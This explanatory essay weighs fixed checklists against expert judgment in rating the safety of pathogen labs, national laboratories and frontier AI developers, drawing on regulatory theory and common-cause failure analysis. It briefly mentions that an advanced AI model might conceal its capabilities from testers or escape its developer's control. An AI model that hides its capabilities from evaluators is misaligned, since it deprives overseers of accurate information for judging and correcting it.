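# Checklists and expert judgment in rating the safety of high-hazard research organisations

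## What a safety rating is and where judgment enters it

A safety rating is a published or official grade of how well an organisation controls the dangers of its work. It may be a letter, a percentage, a colour or a simple pass. Ratings matter most where an accident could harm many people who cannot check the precautions. Three kinds of research organisation fit that description. Pathogen laboratories grow and sometimes alter dangerous microbes. Nuclear laboratories work with radioactive material, reactors or particle accelerators. Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the fear is that a model might help someone build a weapon or might escape its developer's control.

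An assessor can rate a high-hazard research organisation using fixed criteria, expert judgment, or a mix of the two. People in many fields have argued about which to use, and the argument often gets confused because "judgment" can refer to several freedoms that an assessor may or may not have.

Regulators use ratings to decide who may operate, and funders use them to decide whom to pay. The Federal Select Agent Program oversees US work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its inspectors use standardised checklists to certify that a laboratory has appropriate safety and security measures, according to the program's *Preparing for Inspection*. The U.S. Department of Energy grades the contractors that run the ten national laboratories of its Office of Science every year, publishes the grades as report cards, and ties them to each contractor's fee and contract length. WTTW News' *National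 Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026) reported the fees for fiscal year 2025 at two laboratories near Chicago. The contractor at Argonne National Laboratory earned 94% of its available fee, or $6 million, and the contractor at Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory, earned 91%, or about $3.5 million.

Insurers rate safety to set a price. The clearest examples come from nuclear power stations, not laboratories. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that covers US reactors, inspects each site and calculates an Engineering Rating Factor that can add a surcharge to the premium. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the plant operators also set up their own institute to inspect one another, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that insurers gave premium discounts for good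 inspection results.

Ratings also serve the public, which mostly cannot judge safety unaided. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this as one reason for grading AI companies, since the systems are technical and a company may overstate its precautions. Different users need different things from a grade. A regulator needs one that will survive an appeal, while an insurer cares mostly whether it tracks losses, and a method that works well for the regulator may work badly for the insurer.

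### Rules, broad standards and checklists

A rule is a requirement set before the case arises, so applying it is mostly a matter of fact. *Checklist BSL3* (2021) is an inspection form for laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second highest of four containment levels. It reproduces a rule from the US federal regulations that a laboratory must hold drills or exercises at least once a year to test its biosafety plan. An inspector who finds no drill or exercise in the last twelve months can report a breach without forming an opinion about biosafety.

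A broad standard leaves the assessor to decide case by case what counts as meeting it. The same body of regulation has one, which requires containment procedures to be "sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". What is sufficient depends on the microbe, the building and the experiment. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas whoever judges the act gives a standard its content afterwards.

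A checklist is a fixed list of items, each of which the assessor scores separately by stated criteria. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-3 Laboratories*, for example, sets a broad standard beside specific items. The left column repeats the requirement for sufficient containment on line after line, and next to it are things an inspector can look for, such as two consecutive self-closing doors, a hands-free sink, sealed floors and walls, and air that flows inward from clean areas to contaminated ones. The inspector marks each item yes, no or not applicable. Somebody had to judge that these items amount to sufficient containment, and did so once, before anyone had seen the laboratory in question.

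Once the items have been scored, the scores must be combined into a grade. Mechanical combination uses a fixed formula, such as "a laboratory passes if it has at least 18 of 20 items, including inward airflow". In holistic judgment, an expert looks at the same scores and forms an overall view without a formula. She might pass a laboratory with 16 items because the four gaps are trivial, or fail one with 19 because the missing item is the alarm on the exhaust fan.

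Two further terms describe how good the resulting score is. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different assessors give the same organisation the same score. If two inspectors visit a BSL-3 suite on the same day and both mark the airflow as inward, that item is reliable, at least on that occasion. Validity is how well the score measures what it should, here the risk of serious harm. The airflow item is valid to the extent that suites with inward airflow let fewer microbes out. Low reliability limits validity, since two inspectors who disagree cannot both be right, but high reliability does not ensure it. Inspectors will agree on how many doors a laboratory has, even though the count does not show whether staff prop them open for deliveries.

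Evidence on the validity of safety ratings is scarce, so people often settle for agreement between different ratings. For example, the insurers' Engineering Rating Factor correlates with the US reactor regulator's reports and the plant operators' own safety index, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* This is somewhat encouraging, but three bodies with similar training that look at similar evidence could agree and still miss the same problems.

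### Four points at which discretion enters

Discretion is the assessor's freedom to decide what to examine, how to score it, how to weigh it or what to do about it. A rating system can be strict about one of these four decisions and loose about another. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2025) for the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, a nuclear-physics laboratory in Virginia, shows all four.

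The department largely fixes what officials examine. It sets eight goals, including one for safety, health and environmental protection, and divides each into objectives. But it does not fix the evidence in advance, so officials may consider any further information that reaches their office during the year.

Officials have the most discretion when they score an objective. They match the laboratory's performance to worded grades, in which B+ means that it meets expectations, B that it just misses them in "a few aspects", B- in "several" and C+ in "many". The grades don't specify how many aspects count as a few or several. Argonne passed on every goal in its evaluation for 2025, yet WTTW News found in the same evaluation several serious incidents with reactive chemicals and a suspension of radioactive waste shipments after errors in describing their contents. Other officials might have given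 the laboratory a failing grade for safety because of those events, and the wording of the grades would have allowed it. To keep scores consistent, the department's offices meet at the end of the year to compare proposed grades across all ten laboratories. A laboratory that fails a "notable outcome", a specific target set in advance, must also get less than B+ on the objective concerned.

Combining the scores is then pure arithmetic. Safety, health and environment counts for 30% of the management score, business systems for 25%, facilities for 25%, and security and emergency management for 20%. The department mixes the result with the grade for leadership in the proportion three to one, rounds it, and looks up a multiplier for the fee. It is worth running a case through. Suppose a laboratory scores 3.4, a high B+, on everything except safety, where it scores 2.0, a C, which by the department's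 definition means that it significantly misses expectations on many aspects. The management score comes to

0.30 × 2.0 + 0.70 × 3.4 = 2.98

and, with leadership mixed in,

0.75 × 2.98 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 3.085,

which rounds to 3.1. At 3.1 the multiplier is still 100%. On the formula alone, a C in safety costs this contractor none of its fee.

The last decision is what to do with the result, and the department has kept some discretion over it. The contracting officer may unilaterally adjust a rating or cut the fee, depending on how severe a failure was and on any mitigating factors. But a fixed rule prevents a contractor that scores below 2.5 on any management goal from earning extra years on its contract. The laboratory in the example would lose that opportunity, and the officer could also take away part of its fee. The plan also forbids an overall grade for the laboratory, so that readers see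 eight separate grades. Readers seem to want a single grade anyway, and WTTW News reported that Fermilab had received "a B+ overall".

Other systems leave room for judgment at different stages. An inspector using the BSL-3 checklist has little say over what to examine and not much over how to mark it, but somebody still has to decide which failures to test when an item requires that airflow not reverse "under failure conditions". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is strict towards the end of the process, where an action matrix, described in the NRC's *ROP Framework*, links a reactor's graded results to a set level of response. Alaga and colleagues' rubric for AI companies does nearly the opposite. It fixes seven criteria and 21 indicators but leaves the A-to-F grading to the graders' expertise and gives no weights, so anyone who wants one grade per company has to decide the weighting themselves.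 Whether a rating uses a checklist or judgment is therefore four separate questions, and for most working systems the answer is "checklist" to some and "judgment" to others.

Some evidence on which of these decisions matters most comes from ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, which agencies sell to investors. The agencies disagree a good deal. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) attributed 56% of the disagreement to differences in how agencies measured the same attribute, 38% to differences in which attributes they covered, and 6% to differences in weights. These shares need not carry over to laboratories, since ESG agencies rate ordinary companies, but they suggest that weights may be the smallest source of disagreement there too. The study also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores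 on particular categories. If inspectors do the same, their scores on separate checklist items can reflect a single overall judgment.

### Why research organisations are hard to rate

High-hazard research organisations are harder to rate for safety than restaurant kitchens or used cars, because there are few of them, they differ from one another, and they fail too rarely to show whether the ratings were any good.

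There are few high-hazard research organisations to rate. The Office of Science has ten laboratories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria to score AI developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Twelve companies had published one at the time. Twelve cases are too few for any statistical method to show much about 65 criteria.

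High-hazard research organisations also differ from one another. The Federal Select Agent Program has 37 separate inspection checklists, split by containment level, type of host and in some cases individual virus, and these cover only one country's regulated pathogen work. When the 2025 grades for the national laboratories came out, a Fermilab spokesperson said that each laboratory operates with a unique mission. Comparing grades across organisations assumes that a B+ for handling accelerator waste means about the same as a B+ for handling reactive chemicals.

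Research changes from year to year, so a list of precautions for last year's experiments may not cover this year's. In AI, the documents being assessed also change. Stelling and colleagues scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, after their assessment had closed.

Disasters are too rare to calibrate safety ratings against. Suppose ten laboratories run for twenty years, and a good laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year while a bad one has a 1 in 200 chance. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 82% if all ten are good and about 37% if all ten are bad. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help raters distinguish a good group from a bad one, and would help even less in distinguishing good and bad laboratories within a group. Smaller accidents are more common and provide some evidence, and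 Stelling and colleagues observe that older industries built up their safety practices by learning from accidents step by step. They doubt that AI developers can count on the same process, because some of the possible harms would be irreversible or global, capabilities may jump before safeguards exist, and a sufficiently advanced model might conceal its capabilities from testers.

Finally, much of the expertise is inside the organisation being assessed. The people who best understand a new experiment are usually the ones running it. To rate Jefferson Lab on its management goals, the Department of Energy relies partly on the contractor's own assurance systems, which it checks with its own reviews. Alaga and colleagues list as a limitation of their rubric that few people could credibly apply it. A good share of those people presumably work for the companies being assessed, have worked for them,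 or might want to.

### The case for each side

The argument for fixed criteria starts from experts' lack of feedback. An expert who has never seen whether catastrophes follow poor grades has had no chance to find out whether her sense of danger is accurate, so her confidence is weak evidence that she is right. A fixed criterion may be wrong too, but everyone can see what it is, check whether the assessor applied it, and argue for changing it. It applies equally to friendly and hostile laboratories. Laboratories also know beforehand what to do, and Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

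Defenders of judgment can reply that whoever wrote the checklist also had no feedback from catastrophes, and had to guess without seeing the laboratory. An assessor on site at least knows which experiments are under way and can notice a hazard the form doesn't list. She can also tell whether a precaution works, while a criterion often covers only whether it exists. Stelling and colleagues concede this about their own criteria. A developer can score well for defining the level of capability at which extra safeguards begin, even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Recognising this requires an assessor who understands the model and is free to mark the company down.

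## What regulatory and audit theory predicts

Lawyers and economists were debating fixed criteria and discretion long before anyone rated AI companies. They were mostly thinking about courts, tax offices and factories, so their theories need some adapting. Some theories focus on the resources needed to decide a case well, others on how an organisation behaves once it knows what assessors will score, and others on whether the assessor is honest. Nearly all of them are hard to apply to a sector with a handful of fast-changing organisations, such as frontier AI.

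### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Kaplow argues that the choice between a rule and a broad standard depends on how often similar cases recur, because a rule takes more work to write but less to apply. Under a broad standard, the laboratory has to guess at every inspection what the inspector will accept, perhaps with paid advice, and the inspector then has to reach her own view. A rule saves work overall if enough inspections raise the same question. When a case is rare or unlike the others, it takes less work to wait and let the assessor decide.

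The comparison comes down to one division:

N = (extra cost of writing the rule) / (saving per inspection, errors included)

Here N is the number of inspections after which the rule has paid for itself. In an invented example, a regulator spends $900,000 more on writing a good rule than it would on a vague standard, and the rule saves $30,000 at each inspection. Then N = 900,000 / 30,000 = 30. If the sector has nine firms and inspectors visit each twice a year, there are 18 inspections a year, so the rule must stay valid for at least 20 months to repay its cost. If new technology makes it useless after 12 months, it has saved $540,000, leaving the regulator with a net loss of $360,000. In a sector of 200 firms, the same rule would break even in about four weeks.

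Rules usually become outdated gradually, which reduces the total saving. If the rule fits a little less well each month, so that the saving per inspection falls in a straight line from $30,000 to zero over the 20 months, the average saving is $15,000. The 30 inspections then save $450,000, half of what the rule cost to write.

But counting only inspections understates the case for rules. Staff at the nine firms also need to know what the requirement means when no inspector is there, and a clear rule saves them from guessing. Kaplow counts these savings too. If they came to another $30,000 for every inspection, the break-even point in the first example would drop from 20 months to 10.

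Counting the cost of errors matters most for dangerous research. Suppose that the $30,000 consists of $40,000 saved in staff time and fees, less $10,000 because the rule misjudges slightly more cases than an inspector would. If, in place of that $10,000 error cost, the rule adds a 1 in 20,000 chance per inspection of missing a fault that would do $1 billion of damage, the expected cost is $50,000 per inspection. The rule then loses $10,000 per inspection and never breaks even. If the inspector is the one more likely to miss the fault, by the same margin, the rule saves $90,000 per inspection and breaks even after ten. A difference of 1 in 20,000 is far too small to observe in a sector of this size. The model is therefore fairly clear about administrative costs, but its result for catastrophes depends on a difference in risk that has to be estimated from outside the model.

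For a small, fast-changing sector, Kaplow's model favours broad standards for new issues and rules for stable ones. Even in frontier AI, some questions change little from one generation of models to the next, such as who may enter a server room and whether staff can report a danger without going through their manager.

A regulator can also make rules through precedent. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) discusses how precedent changes legal commands over time. If an inspector decides that a certain freezer alarm is inadequate and publishes her reasons, and later inspectors follow her, the broad standard becomes a rule about alarms. This costs less than writing rules in advance because the regulator settles only the questions that come up, which suits a sector of nine firms. However, the first laboratory penalised for such an alarm has a fair complaint, because it could not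 have known the alarm would be judged inadequate.

### Rules that fit badly, and principles as a remedy

A rule that is easy to apply can still miss its purpose. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) analyses two ways this happens: a rule is over-inclusive when it requires something useless in the case at hand, and under-inclusive when it permits something harmful. The requirement that a BSL-3 laboratory hold a drill every year can be both. A laboratory that evacuated well for a real alarm last month may still have to spend a morning on a useless drill. The under-inclusiveness could matter much more, because a laboratory where staff walk through the same script every January also passes, even if nobody there has ever practised for a failed exhaust fan.

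Kaplow separates the timing of a requirement from its level of detail, so bad fit is not a defect of rules as such, though people often treat it as one. A regulator can write a rule with as many conditions and exceptions as it likes, and an inspector with complete freedom may still be crude, for example by checking the door seals and little else. On this view, critics who set a simple rule against a subtle inspector are really comparing a simple test with a complex one. That seems right, and it weakens the usual complaint about checklists. The complaint still holds in part, because each added condition costs money to write and can go out of date. Simple rules also encourage people to look for ways around them, a problem that Kaplow takes up in the 1997 survey. Extra detail closes some of these routes but can open others at the edges of the new exceptions.

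John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, built a theory of legal certainty on this last difficulty. In *Rules and Principles*, Braithwaite (2002) accepted the conventional view that rules are predictable for conduct that is simple, stable and of modest economic importance. He argued that principles, meaning broad requirements that an assessor must interpret, can give more certainty than rules when conduct is complex and changing and large interests are at stake.

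The mechanism is easiest to see in taxation. A company with a lot of money at stake hires advisers to find an arrangement that satisfies the words of a rule but defeats its purpose. The legislature writes another rule to stop it, and the advisers look for a way around that one too. After some years the law is so long that each official knows and enforces only parts of it. Each rule is precise, but neither the company nor the official can predict how the whole body of law will apply to a new arrangement. A short principle against avoidance is vague, but everyone can predict that it will apply to a blatant scheme. Braithwaite also drew on evidence on how consistently inspectors rated nursing homes.

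His remedy keeps the rules but makes them subordinate to principles. *Making tax law more certain*, a companion paper, sets out the steps. The legislature first defines overarching principles, including a general one against avoidance, and makes them binding on taxpayers. It then adds a set of rules for the complex area of tax law. Where a rule and a principle conflict, the principle prevails, so the rules serve only as help in applying it. In a pathogen laboratory, the binding requirement would be that containment is sufficient for the experiment, and the airflow and door specifications would show what normally suffices. An inspector could then fail a laboratory that met every specification but was running an experiment the specifications were not designed for.

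Frontier AI fits Braithwaite's conditions closely because the work is complex, it changes within months, and enormous sums of money are at stake. His theory therefore predicts that ratings of AI developers will become less predictable as a list of detailed criteria grows longer. However, the certainty he expects from principles depends on regulators and firms sharing an understanding of what the principles require, which they develop by talking to each other over years. The AI sector is small enough to make these conversations easy, but too young to have had years of them.

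The literature cited in Black (2008) shows the same argument in financial regulation, accounting and tax law in the 2000s. Britain's Financial Services Authority was a prominent advocate of regulating by principles. In 2009, after the banking crisis, its chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that the approach does not work with people who have no principles. This is a serious objection to part of Braithwaite's theory, because a principle deters a clever firm only if the firm expects an official to invoke it successfully against a product that breaks no specific rule.

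### Regulating equipment, results or management

A requirement can be precise or vague whatever it is about. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted regulation by the stage of an organisation's work at which it applies. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps, such as two self-closing doors. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the firm to analyse its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow it. The safety frameworks of AI developers are plans of this kind, although the companies began writing them voluntarily.

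Performance-based regulation needs results that the government can measure at reasonable cost. Technology-based regulation needs similar firms that do not change their methods much, because otherwise no single piece of equipment suits them all. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for regulating management where firms differ and results are hard to measure, because neither of the other types works well there. Their examples are food processing, where laboratory tests for bacteria can come back after the meat has shipped, and chemical plants, where the accidents to be prevented are already improbable. High-hazard research is an even clearer case, because the result to be measured is the absence of a catastrophe and no two laboratories do the same work.

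Regulating management succeeds only if the firm has a reason both to plan honestly and to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. Write C for the cost of planning, M for the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan (negative if the precautions cost it more than they return), P₁ for the expected penalty for not planning, and P₂ for the expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing. The firm learns M only once it has planned, so it decides whether to plan on its estimate, E(M). It plans if

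E(M) − C > −P₁,

and, having planned, it carries the plan out if

M > −P₂.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hazard review costs a laboratory $100,000 and the laboratory expects to gain $60,000 from acting on it. The laboratory will do the review only if the expected penalty for skipping it is above $40,000. Suppose the review then shows that the exhaust system needs a repair that would cost the laboratory $500,000 more than it would gain. An expected penalty of $40,000 is too small to prompt that repair, which requires an expected penalty above $500,000. If inspectors catch one case in ten, the fine must be more than $5 million.

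When a firm's interests overlap with the public's, a duty to plan may be enough. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but doesn't require them to follow their plans. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But Coglianese and Lazer think firms more often lack sufficient reason both to plan and to act. This is almost certainly true of organisations whose research poses catastrophic risks, since most of the people a precaution would protect are outside the organisation that pays for it.

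In the model, if the government enforces only the plans that firms draw up voluntarily, firms may plan less than they would with no enforcement at all, or hide what they find, because planning creates obligations. This is a problem for AI safety frameworks. To avoid it, the regulator has to require the planning as well and be able to see the data behind it.

Some evidence suggests that regulating management can work. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared changes at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found a measurable improvement in environmental performance where the rules applied. The study could measure this because plants report their toxic releases in a public inventory. Nobody can count the escapes that a laboratory's biosafety plan prevented, so the result shows only that requiring organisations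 to plan can change their behaviour where someone can check the outcome.

Coglianese and Lazer leave open how precise the requirements should be. If a rule requires "appropriate" procedures, inspectors may be unable to enforce it without being arbitrary, and some may read the ambiguity in the firm's favour. If the rule spells everything out, the firm loses the flexibility that justified regulating its management. One compromise, close to Braithwaite's arrangement, is to make general requirements binding and put the detail in non-binding guidance. Another is to also require a few measured results, as the US Department of Agriculture did when it combined its planning rules for meat plants with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

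How often an inspector needs to visit depends on what they are checking. An annual visit is enough to confirm that a firm has bought a refrigerator. An inspector may have to be there almost all the time to see whether staff keep the work surfaces clean, because staff may clean only when someone is watching. This suggests that yearly checklist visits to a research laboratory will be better at finding missing equipment than bad habits.

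### What organisations do once someone scores them

The theories so far consider only whether an organisation meets a requirement. Audit theory looks at what else changes when an organisation prepares for assessment. Its best-known work, *The Audit Society* (1997) by the accounting scholar Michael Power, is an attempt to explain why auditing had spread through British hospitals, universities and companies. Auditors usually can't check the work itself, because there is too much of it and it is too specialised. They instead check the organisation's own system for controlling the work, and that system has to produce documents they can follow. Organisations therefore put effort into making themselves auditable, which is different from making themselves safe.

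Power described two effects that auditing can have on an organisation. The organisation may set up a department that satisfies the auditors while everybody else carries on as before. Or the audit's demands may change the work, so that a scientist spends the afternoon documenting a risk assessment when she would once have been watching a new colleague handle samples. In both cases the auditor's report reassures outsiders, but neither they nor the auditor can easily tell how much of the reassurance is justified.

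Audit theory predicts that auditors in a small, fast-changing sector will understand new work less well and rely more on documents about it, so the best-rated developer may be the one with the best compliance department rather than the safest one. However, Power's book is more an interpretation of British institutions than a test, and he did not measure whether audited organisations became less safe. Keeping documents can also help safety. A laboratory that records its exhaust pressure every day for the auditor will also notice when the pressure drops, if someone reads the record.

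Economists reach a similar worry by another route. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model (1991) concerns an employee who divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Let t₁ be the hours on the measured task, t₂ the hours on the unmeasured one, and α the reward for each measured hour. In the simplest version the employee chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

α·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂),

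where C is the personal cost of the total effort. An hour is equally tiring on either task and only the first task pays, so any α above zero draws all the effort into the first task. With α at zero, a conscientious employee will still put in some hours and is willing to divide them as the employer asks. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best reward for measured performance may therefore be none at all.

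Suppose a safety officer has ten hours a week to divide between records, which raters score, and watching how people work, which they can't score. If safety is, for illustration, the product of the hours spent on each, five hours on each gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the laboratory then pays her a bonus for its rating and she responds by working 14 hours, 13 of them on records, the rating rises but safety falls to 13 × 1 = 13.

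The argument assumes that the tasks compete for the same time. If the officer can fill in the records only by inspecting the laboratory, more effort on one task means more on the other, and the bonus does some good. Checklist designers should therefore prefer items that are hard to complete without doing the real work. In a fast-changing sector, the unmeasured share of safety is probably large, because measures take time to develop and the newest hazards don't have any yet. The model then predicts that attaching fees or licences to the measurable part will draw effort away from those hazards.

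Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Charles Goodhart made this observation in 1975, when he was an economist at the Bank of England. Suppose a regulator knows that five of ten laboratories are careful and five are careless, but not which ones. All the careful laboratories keep their training logs up to date, and so does one of the careless ones. A laboratory with good logs is then careful with probability 5/6, or 83%, so the logs are a useful sign. The regulator adds them to its checklist, and within a year all ten laboratories have perfect logs. The laboratories are no less careful than before, but the probability that one with good logs is careful has dropped to 50%, which is what the regulator would have guessed without looking at any logs.

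Inward airflow reduces risk directly, so a laboratory that installs it properly just to please an inspector still makes its neighbours safer. Tidy logs are mainly a sign of careful managers, and they become a weaker sign when laboratories keep them tidy for the inspector. Goodhart's law therefore threatens some checklist items much more than others, especially those used as proxies for culture or competence. In a large, stable sector, raters could see that an item had become less informative and replace it, but with nine firms and hardly any accidents, they might not notice.

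People may also game a measure deliberately. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines gaming in the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government gave hospitals and ambulance services zero to three stars, largely for meeting targets, and managers could lose their jobs over the result. The paper distinguishes three kinds. Managers who expect next year's target to depend on this year's performance hold back, which is called a ratchet effect. Performance can also bunch around the target, because nobody gains from exceeding it. And managers can meet the target in a way that defeats its purpose. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the limit. Some hospitals, which had four hours to deal with emergency patients, kept them waiting outside in ambulances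 so that the four hours would not begin until staff were ready.

Reported waiting times also fell a great deal in this period, and gaming doesn't explain all of the fall. Bevan and Hood complained that the government had no audit that could separate the real gains from the false ones. One of their remedies was to make it harder for managers to predict what assessors would check. Theory predicts more gaming among nine well-funded firms with a lot at stake in a grade than in an average hospital, since each firm can afford specialists in the criteria. The checks will also be hard to keep secret. If an assessor asks one firm an unexpected question, the other eight may have an answer ready within days.

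### The case for tying the assessor's hands

The theories of measurement and gaming make expert discretion look attractive, since it is hard to prepare for an examination when the examiner can ask anything, but capture theory gives reasons to doubt the examiner. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want and run it for their own benefit. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled a regulator that knows more about a firm than the legislature does and can conceal what it knows in return for favours. The legislature may then do better by making the firm's treatment depend less on the regulator's reports, even though this discards useful information. Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel (1996) similarly concluded that an employer whose supervisors have favourites may gain from making pay less sensitive to the supervisors' appraisals.

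An assessor may favour a company because she hopes for a job there, depends on it for access to the next model, or has long been friends with the person whose work she is grading. These motives are more common than bribery, and she may not notice their effect on her. A fixed criterion limits that effect. If a laboratory has held no drill for 18 months, a friendly assessor could still generously rate its preparedness "adequate", but she would have to record something false to pass it on a criterion that specifies how recently a drill must have been held.

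The theory predicts severe problems for a small sector. If there are nine firms, an assessor who offends three of them loses a third of the possible employers for her skills. Private auditors may not solve this, because Coglianese and Lazer expect auditors whom the firms choose and pay to be at least marginally more lax than government inspectors. The regulator then has to find out whether the firm complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed.

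Rules offer only partial protection, because a small group of rich firms is well placed to influence their drafting. A lenient rule benefits all nine firms until the regulator revises it, so they have a common interest in lobbying for it, whereas a lenient inspector usually helps one firm on one occasion. However, outsiders can read a lenient rule and object to it, while very few people will ever learn that an inspector was lenient.

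Broad standards also have a weakness when there are few firms. An assessor who must decide what counts as reasonable care will naturally look at what other firms do. If all nine firms do little, and each knows that the others do little, the assessor will come to treat doing little as reasonable care, even if no one has corrupted the assessor.

### Where the theories conflict

The theories conflict most clearly over how precise requirements should be. Kaplow and Braithwaite both give reasons to use broad requirements in a fast-changing sector, while capture theory gives reasons to use narrow ones in a small sector. Frontier AI is both fast-changing and small, so the choice depends on whether assessors would miss more danger by following out-of-date rules or by being too friendly with the organisations they rate, and this can't be determined from theory.

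A regulator might avoid part of this conflict by giving assessors discretion only to lower a rating. They could mark down a firm that satisfies every rule and still looks dangerous, but they could not pass a firm that breaks one. An honest assessor could then catch hazards that the rules left out. A captured assessor would never mark a firm down, so the public would be about as well protected as under a plain checklist. However, firms would still have to follow obsolete rules that make no sense for them, and a hostile assessor could seriously harm a firm, so firms would need some way to appeal.

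Theories also conflict over whether to publish the criteria. Kaplow's argument for rules depends partly on firms knowing beforehand what to do, while Bevan and Hood want firms to be less sure of what assessors will check. A regulator can largely satisfy both aims by publishing the requirements but not which records, rooms or days it will sample. This works only as far as the published requirements cover what matters, so assessors have to be free to look beyond them when a new hazard appears.

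The theories are harder to reconcile on how much should depend on the grade. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm takes a precaution only if the penalty for skipping it exceeds its cost, and precautions against catastrophe can be very expensive. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a large reward for the measurable part of safety draws effort away from the rest. Capture theory also counts against large penalties, because they make a friendly assessor more valuable to the firm. The least bad arrangement is probably to attach heavy penalties to items that directly reduce risk and that inspectors can verify, and light ones to items that merely indicate good management. But that puts little pressure on management, which is where Coglianese and Lazer would have focused regulation in this kind of sector.

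Power regards the audit of management systems as the form of checking most likely to produce empty reassurance, while Coglianese and Lazer regard the regulation of management as the best option available for a varied sector with unmeasurable results. But they also warn that firms may treat planning as a paper exercise, and they say success depends on a regulator who can tell whether the analysis behind a plan was rigorous. In frontier AI, many of the people who could tell have ties to the developers. Hiring them creates a risk of capture, but without them a regulator will have to judge the plans largely by their paperwork.

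## Why adding up scores can miss risks that interact

An assessor who scores every item correctly can still give a dangerous laboratory a good rating. If she adds up the scores, she treats each precaution as though it works or fails on its own, but several may depend on the same people, money or equipment.

### Two laboratories with identical scores

Two hypothetical laboratories, Alder and Birch, each have three barriers against an escape: a sealed cabinet, a room with inward airflow and an outer airlock. Any one barrier is enough to stop a microbe, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. An inspector who tests the barriers carefully will give both laboratories the same score on each item.

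At Alder the failures are independent, so the chance that all three barriers fail in the same year is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. At Birch, a single contractor services all three barriers from a single maintenance budget. In any year there is a 0.1% chance that a botched service or a budget cut disables all of them together. This is part of the 1% for each barrier, so no barrier at Birch is worse than its counterpart at Alder. But Birch's chance of losing all three is just over 0.1%, about 1,000 times Alder's.

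Engineers call Birch's problem a common-cause failure. The usual way to calculate it is the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. The factor β is the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. If p is the barrier's yearly chance of failure, then βp is the shared part and (1 − β)p is the barrier's own. With n barriers, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

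P ≈ [(1 − β)p]ⁿ + βp.

For Birch, p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, so the risk is 0.009³ + 0.001 = 0.0010007. Nearly all of it comes from the last term, which does not depend on n. A fourth barrier of the same quality, serviced by the same contractor, would therefore barely reduce Birch's risk, while an independent fourth barrier at Alder would cut the risk there a hundredfold. An assessor who awards a point per barrier would add one point to each laboratory's score.

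Even a tiny β would double the risk of total failure compared with Alder's. The two terms are about equal when β = p², which is 0.0001 here, meaning that only one barrier failure in 10,000 comes from a shared cause. Nobody could measure β that precisely. As Rausand and Lundteigen point out, though, the model treats every shared cause as disabling all the barriers. If the contractor's mistakes usually disable two barriers and leave the third working, the model overstates Birch's risk.

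A shared cause consists of a root cause, such as a technician's faulty gauge, and a coupling factor that exposes several barriers to it, here the shared contractor. Birch could buy better gauges, which would also prevent some failures of single barriers, or it could give the airlock its own contractor and budget. In the second case, total failure would require the shared cause to disable the other two barriers and the airlock to fail separately. The risk would drop to about 1 in 90,000, even if the new contractor was no better than the old one, but none of the three item scores would change.

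Because β is hard to measure, engineers often estimate it with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. Each yes earns points, and the total gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors. An earlier checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, grades eight features and can give a β from 0.1% to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen list complaints that even designers find some of the IEC questions ambiguous, that the scores seem arbitrary, and that a firm may improve on one or two points and see no change in β. The IEC checklist is crude, but it shows that fixed criteria can deal with interaction if they cover the connections between barriers.

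The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same idea when it grades the seriousness of inspection findings. If a deficiency could have affected all the redundant components in a system, the NRC adjusts the probability that they fail together, and in its experience this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the finding's risk. However, the NRC's reactor models usually group components that are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A cabinet and an airlock have little in common except the contractor, so an analyst who grouped equipment by type would probably put them in separate groups.

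### Averages, minimums, vetoes and products

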